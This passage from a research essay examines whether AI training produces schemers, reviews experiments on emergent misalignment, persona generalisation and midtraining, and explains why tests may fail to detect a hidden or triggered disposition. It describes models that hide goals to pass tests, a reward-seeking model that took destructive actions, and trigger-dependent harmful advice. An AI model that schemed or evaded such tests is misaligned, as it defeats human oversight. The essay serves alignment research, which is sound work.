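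Carlsmith adds that a non-schemer may be just as close to the starting model. For example, a small change could turn a model that wants round gold things into one that wants gold coins. Hubinger's comparison also leaves out a model that wants reward for the current episode, which would do at least as well in training as a schemer. Many long-term goals would produce a schemer, so one of them may happen to be near. But if the model starts with short-term goals, adopting any of them requires it to care about the more distant future. If training has difficulty producing that change, every schemer is far away. The change is probably even harder in a model whose goals are a tangle of habits and impulses aimed at the current episode, with no single setting for how far ahead it looks.

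The last step of Hubinger's story also has a problem. If a schemer would perform equally well whatever its goal was, training doesn't keep that goal fixed. Hubinger notes that regularisation could still change it. Carlsmith reports Katja Grace's objection that the model might drift from one schemer goal to another. A model that expects this has less reason to scheme, because scheming may not preserve its current goal.

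Experiments support only part of the story. The coin-collecting agent shows that models can learn proxies, and the differences between fine-tuned copies of BERT show that the course of training can affect how a model treats unusual inputs. Neither shows a proxy turning into a long-term goal because the change raised the reward. Hubinger argues for that step by reasoning about what would improve performance, and he cites no experiment that tests it.

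In another version that Carlsmith considers, the long-term goal appears on its own, and the model starts to scheme once it understands its situation. This avoids the problem of small steps but doesn't explain why the goal would be long-term and ambitious, which he calls one of the weaker parts of the traditional story. Until the model understands its training, it would pursue such a goal openly, and developers could penalise it. But they might miss some of these goals, or not know when the model begins to understand its training. A language model trained on text about machine learning may be close to that point before fine-tuning starts. Developers may also give a model long-term goals on purpose, because they want it to carry out long projects.

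### When a shorter goal earns more reward

Carlsmith notes that one version of the simplicity argument requires no inductive bias, since a goal that uses fewer parameters leaves more of them available for increasing reward. He prefers arguments of this kind because we know that training selects for reward. Similarly, if a buyer wants the cheapest house but also has tastes we know little about, we should predict the purchase mainly from the prices. Hubinger told him that arguing from reward and arguing from inductive bias address the same question, since we can compare rewards for a given bias or biases for a given reward. Carlsmith isn't convinced that this makes the distinction irrelevant.

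The argument assumes that parameters are scarce. They weren't scarce in the image networks that could memorise random labels, but they are probably scarcer in a language model, which never predicts all of its training text perfectly and so can still benefit from extra capacity. Even on the generous estimate from the last section, though, a schemer would free only a millionth of the parameters. If 1% more parameters lowered the loss by 0.1% (an invented rate), freeing that many would lower it by one part in ten million.

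Carlsmith mentions Paul Christiano's suggestion that such savings matter more early in training, when few of a model's parameters do anything useful. But saving computation also matters more then, and scheming requires extra reasoning, which uses computation. A model at that stage is also least able to scheme successfully. If we judge models by the reward they earn, we have to count the extra reasoning against scheming too.

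### What follows for safety

If the counting argument provides no evidence, the probability of scheming returns to what it was before we heard it. Belrose and Pope go further and put it at 0.1% or less. A figure that low requires evidence that training steers away from schemers, and good performance on new data doesn't provide it. A network that gets unseen additions right hasn't merely memorised its examples. But a capable schemer would pass the equivalent test, because it would answer new questions correctly for as long as that served its goal.

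One could also argue that scheming is unlikely because a schemer needs a long-term goal, an understanding of its training, and good reason to think that behaving well now will benefit it later. If these conditions were independent and each had a probability of 10%, the probability of all three would be 0.1%. But they aren't independent, and developers who want AI systems to run long projects on their own are making the first two more likely.

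Doubts about the simplicity bias therefore weaken the case for scheming, but they don't show that training is safe. They also weaken the optimistic argument that training will find the intended goal because it is the simplest one that fits. Even a proof that training never produces schemers would not rule out models like the coin-collecting agent, which pursued the wrong goal without hiding it.

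## Can the bias that matters for alignment be measured directly?

Researchers can directly measure part of the bias that matters for alignment by training a language model on data that fit several dispositions equally well, then testing it in situations where those dispositions lead to different behaviour. This avoids having to infer a model's goals from the claim that training prefers simple functions. But the results depend heavily on what the model learned in pretraining, and the method fails for a schemer that can recognise a test.

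Such experiments start with training that is ambiguous between two goals. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines training as ambiguous if the same policies are optimal for both goals in every training situation. The paper proves that such training can produce a model that pursues the unintended goal in new situations, as the coin-collecting agent did. The proof shows only that this is possible, so we need experiments to find out which goal a model learns.

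### Insecure code and hostile answers

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security hole. The model then sometimes gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, such as praising dictators or recommending crimes. Betley and colleagues called this "emergent misalignment". Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate of such answers depends on the questions. It was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected afterwards because the answers were interesting, but 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

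*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two controls in which the effect didn't appear. In one, the answers contained secure code, and in the other, the code was insecure but the request gave an educational reason for it, such as a security course. The second control is more informative, because the model learned to write nearly the same code without becoming hostile. The behavior that spread to other topics therefore seems to depend on what the answers imply about the assistant's intentions.

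Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, using 6,000 questions per subject. Training on wrong answers made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers didn't. Safety training isn't the cause, since a version of GPT-4o without it responded similarly. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also caused misalignment in o3-mini, a reasoning model. A reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written answer, so Wang and colleagues suggest that general misalignment is "easy to specify" for a model that already represents it.

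With insecure code, the effect is less reliable in other models. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code, only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned from the insecure code with both random seeds. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, couldn't reproduce the educational control in a 14-billion-parameter model. After training on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% when the same code was framed as educational. The conclusion about implied intentions therefore rests mainly on results from larger models.

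### Why the general solution wins

A model could fit the insecure-code data either by writing bad code and otherwise staying unchanged, or by becoming harmful in general. Turner, Soligo, Nanda and colleagues investigated why training produces the general solution. They first made datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports, which cause general harmfulness more cleanly in small models.

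They then had to produce a narrow solution for comparison. Ordinary fine-tuning on bad medical advice made the model harmful on other topics too, so they added a penalty for changing its answers to questions outside medicine:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{medical}}(\theta) + \lambda\, D(p_\theta,\, p_{\theta_0})$$

θ₀ stands for the parameters before fine-tuning, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and D is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model's predictions on non-medical questions are from the old model's. With the penalty, the model gave bad medical advice but behaved normally on other topics. So the network can represent the narrow solution, and gradient descent can reach it, but ordinary training doesn't reach it.

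Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that, for a parameter change of a given size, the general solution had a lower loss on the medical data than the narrow one, so the narrow solution needed a larger change to do equally well. The general solution was also more robust, because random disturbances to the learned change raised its loss less. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) summarise this finding in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, writing that the general solution is much easier to achieve, as measured by efficiency and stability.

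A model with two adjustable weights shows how a small parameter change can have broad effects. Suppose the pretrained network has a strong signal for "speak as a reckless person", which is active on every question, and a weak signal that is active only on medical questions. Let a and b be the changes to the weights on these signals. Harmfulness rises by 10a + b on medical questions and by 10a on all others, and the training data require a rise of 5 on medical questions. Gradient descent from a = b = 0 finds the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm, as in the linear models discussed earlier:

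$$a = \frac{50}{101} \approx 0.495, \qquad b = \frac{5}{101} \approx 0.050$$

Harmfulness on other questions then rises by 4.95, or 99% of the rise on medical questions. A purely narrow solution needs a = 0 and b = 5, a change about ten times as large. Training reaches the general solution here because the pretrained network already has a strong signal that affects every topic, not because anything in the medical data favours it.

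The comparison by Soligo and colleagues therefore measures two of the notions of simplicity introduced earlier, norm and flatness, but applies them to the change from the pretrained parameters. It doesn't measure program length or show which solution would be simpler for a network trained from scratch. The narrow solutions it compares with the general one were produced by a single penalty, and another method might find a narrow solution that needs a smaller change.

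### A case where the narrow rule wins

Description length would also predict the general solution, since "give bad advice" is shorter than "give bad advice about medicine". To tell the two explanations apart, we need cases in which models learn the longer rule. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) report some in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They fine-tuned models on four behaviours, such as always mentioning goblins, with the same system prompt (an instruction placed before the user's question) in every training example. "Mention goblins" and "mention goblins when this prompt is present" fit such data equally well, but the first is shorter.

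The rule a model learned depended on the prompt used in training. When that prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the goblins also appeared under most other prompts. With some unusual training prompts, they appeared mostly under the training prompt itself. Zhao and colleagues measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal signals from their usual state before fine-tuning. Across 15 prompts, the correlation between this distance and how narrow the behaviour stayed was 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for another.

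They also changed the distance deliberately. They first trained a model to answer under a playful persona as it would with no system prompt, which cut the distance from 0.0221 to 0.0014. They then trained it under that persona to flatter users. Flattery ended up 5.6 percentage points more common under the playful prompt than under others, compared with 26.0 points without the first step. For goblins the gap shrank only from 61.9 to 51.3 points, so distance isn't the whole explanation. Still, the first step changed only the model's starting point, and the description of each rule stayed the same.

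*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports a related effect. If a prompt during training asks for an unwanted trait, training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behavior, and the model may learn to show the trait only when something in the context calls for it. The method works only if the prompt describes the right trait. The experiments cover only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

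### Varying the training recipe

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, tested whether ordinary training choices affect how far a disposition spreads. They fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on unsafe or flattering answers in one domain, then measured the rate of such answers there and in other domains. For each pair of domains, the two rates approximately followed

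$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) = \alpha + \beta\, \Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Models of different families and sizes mostly fell near the same line. Changing the learning rate, the weight decay or the length of training largely moved a model along the line, so less spread usually meant that the model had also learned less in the trained domain. In one 14-billion-parameter model, the slope β varied by at most 0.13 across settings of weight decay.

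The choice of layers to train had a larger effect. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the last three layers on unsafe advice, the slope was lower by a median of 0.28 than when they trained all the layers of the same model. But flattery spread almost completely to other domains, whichever layers they trained. So some dispositions are much more general than others, even when they are learned in the same way.

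The curve may also explain a result that seems to contradict the preference for general solutions. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models had learned on average 93% of the insecure-code task before they became measurably misaligned, and they recommend stopping training early. On an invented line with α = −2 and β = 0.6, the rate elsewhere is about 13% when the trained behaviour appears 93% of the time, and about 44% when it appears 99.9% of the time. Most of the spread can therefore come with the last few per cent of learning, even if the model has moved towards the general solution from the start. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two papers measure learning differently and use different data.

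Zhang and colleagues tried different learning rate schedules when training a model on risky financial advice, but none produced a substantially less misaligned model with an equal or lower training loss. The general solution thus seems to be robust to the choice of schedule, at least for one model and one dataset.

Mukherjee and colleagues used AdamW throughout, so these experiments don't test the effect of the optimiser. In the example with two weights, sign descent would change a and b equally, and 91% of the harmfulness would spread to other questions instead of 99%. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* reports that switching from Adam to Muon for fine-tuning disrupts pretrained knowledge, and that stronger updates disrupt it more. It doesn't report whether the switch changes a model's dispositions.

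### The same fine-tuning data after different pretraining

If the pretrained network determines which solution is easy, changing what a model learns before fine-tuning should change its disposition even when the fine-tuning data stay the same. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Model Spec Midtraining* by adding a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, called midtraining. They trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter model on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences by a liking for affordable things, and another copy on documents that explained the same preferences by a liking for American things. Both copies then received identical fine-tuning on preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards the first copy favoured affordable art and transport, and the second expressed more pro-American political opinions.

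*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examined how firmly midtraining determines which of two dispositions a model learns. The models assigned crews to trading voyages in an invented world, either by following a charter of rules that never mention cost or by maximising profit. They read documents about one disposition, then learned from 8,192 examples in which both led to the same choice. In a second version, 164 of the examples (2%) favoured the opposite disposition to the one in the documents.

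| Midtraining documents | Measured choice | After ambiguous examples | With 2% opposing examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | follows the charter | 90% | 13% |
| Profit | maximises profit | 92% | 46% |

The first column of results is direct evidence that earlier training can select the disposition. The second is less surprising than it looks, because the data are no longer ambiguous. Once 2% of the examples favour profit over the charter, maximising profit fits all the examples and following the charter fits only 98%. The difference between the two rows is more informative, because the same number of opposing examples moved the charter model much further than the profit model. This suggests that the models leaned towards profit for other reasons, and Baines and colleagues acknowledge that this may come from ordinary pretraining.

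Reinforcement learning weakened the effect of midtraining. In a different model, midtraining on text about the charter raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning on the same task without written reasoning. When the model reasoned in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheaper crew. Most of these results come from a single random seed.

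In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, changing only the pretraining text about AI. They then gave the models two sets of questions, which asked them to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action as an AI assistant. Synthetic documents about AI made up about 1% of the training text and covered scenarios like those in the first set of questions but not those in the second.

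| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered | Misaligned choices, scenarios not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The differences partly survived later training. After identical fine-tuning, and when prompted to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on text about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on text about misaligned AI was also less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text. So later training doesn't simply preserve a fixed amount of good or bad behaviour added during pretraining.

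### Learning which character to be

A popular explanation for these results is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of people, and fine-tuning mostly changes which of them it imitates. A person who hides security holes in code is probably malicious in other ways, so a model that becomes more like that person also answers unrelated questions differently. In later work on "weird generalisation", Betley and colleagues trained a model to use outdated names for birds. Although learning only to use those names would have fit the data, the model also behaved as if it were living in the nineteenth century, for example by describing the telegraph as a recent invention.

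Measurements inside the models support this account. Wang and colleagues found a direction in GPT-4o's activations that responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Steering the original model along this direction made it misaligned, and steering misaligned models the opposite way made them behave better. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions for character traits form early in pretraining and can still steer the finished assistant.

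*Story Imprinting* (2026) used stories to test which characters an assistant resembles. In one experiment, helpful characters started talking about bees when someone told them not to do something, while dismissive characters talked about crows. After fine-tuning on both kinds of story, the assistant was more likely to talk about bees than crows. In another experiment, the assistant picked up more habits from characters linked to elite universities than from otherwise identical characters linked to less prestigious ones. Both results depend on which people the model already represents as similar to its assistant, and neither follows from the length of the rule.

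Some evidence complicates this account. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced the relevant internal features to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers written from the same content did. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep different characters apart. If so, part of the effect would come from losing that ability rather than from adopting a particular character.

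Nadaf tested whether general misalignment spreads because it lies along flat directions of the loss. He compared the model's signals for identical text under a "reckless" and a "cautious" system prompt, and found that the differences shared a few directions across four unrelated subjects. Removing these directions during fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour. The loss was about seven times as curved along a related set of directions in parameter space as along random ones, so flatness can't explain why the model moves that way. This result is compatible with the finding that the general solution is more robust, because robustness concerns the loss around the fine-tuned solution, while Nadaf measured curvature at the starting point.

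These experiments support the earlier point that a random network's prior over functions may matter little after pretraining. Some of that prior's bias could survive pretraining, but Li and colleagues, Baines and colleagues, and Tice and colleagues changed dispositions by changing only the training text, with the architecture and optimiser fixed. An argument about which goals are simplest would have to address simplicity for a network already trained on a large part of the internet.

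### When the test can't tell the difference

All these experiments work because the researchers know how the competing dispositions differ and can build a test that separates them. Other tests can miss the difference. The charter models trained with and without the 2% of opposing examples talked about the charter in much the same way and stated similar preferences for following rules, but made opposite choices when they assigned crews. Baines and colleagues compare this with an experiment by Qi and colleagues (2026), who trained a model to seek reward. That model took destructive actions to get reward, but looked just like a normal model in ordinary chat tests.

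A disposition can also depend on a trigger, in which case tests without the trigger will miss the disposition. *Story Imprinting* fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories, 100 of them about a helper who gives subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The resulting model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one.

Scheming is harder to test for because a schemer misbehaves when it judges that it can get away with it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) notes that even a reward-seeking model, which needn't have any long-term plan, typically behaves just like one that wants what its developers intend. A schemer would also try to pass any test it recognised. Suppose we start with Carlsmith's estimate of a 25% chance of scheming, and assume that a schemer would pass a test 95% of the time and a non-schemer would always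 pass. A pass then lowers the probability of scheming only to about 24%. If a schemer were so poor at recognising tests that it would pass only 5% of the time, a pass would lower the probability to under 2%.

Good behaviour is therefore useful evidence about weak models but poor evidence about strong ones. Emergent misalignment doesn't provide the missing evidence about strong models, because it is almost the reverse of scheming. The training data reward bad behaviour, and the model becomes openly hostile instead of hiding a goal behind good behaviour.

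### Extrapolating to stronger models

The best reason to extrapolate is that the findings hold across quite different models. Mukherjee and colleagues' lines cover several model families, including one that isn't a transformer. For a model they had left out, the researchers could predict how far unsafe advice would spread with a median R² of 0.67 (1 would be perfect), and how far flattery would spread with a median R² of 0.94. The most capable models are also pretrained on human text before they learn to be assistants, so they too start with a large stock of characters. If anything, the insecure-code experiments suggest that larger models generalise more broadly from narrow data.

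That trend is also a reason for caution, because someone who had tested only models below 200 billion parameters on insecure code would have concluded that emergent misalignment was rare or absent. An average can also hide exceptions. For one pair of domains, Mukherjee and colleagues found a slope of 0.16 in one model and slopes between 0.39 and 0.66 in the other four.

Reinforcement learning is a more serious obstacle. Developers now use a lot of it, and researchers disagree about its effect on earlier dispositions. According to Baines and colleagues, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found that improvements from midtraining can persist through reinforcement learning, while Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI found that the effects of midtraining tend to disappear when a model learns to reason. If 164 examples can reverse a disposition that came from 190 million tokens of text, long training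 on tasks that consistently reward something slightly different from what developers want could do the same.

Most of these experiments also offer a choice between dispositions that are familiar from human writing, such as thrift, malice or respect for rules. A model can adopt these by imitating characters in its training data, but the schemer in Hubinger's argument works out its strategy for itself. A model might learn to do that by imitating fictional AIs that scheme, in which case experiments like those of Tice and colleagues are relevant. If it learned to scheme through its own planning during long reinforcement learning, the ease with which a small model adopts a character would be little evidence of how likely that is.
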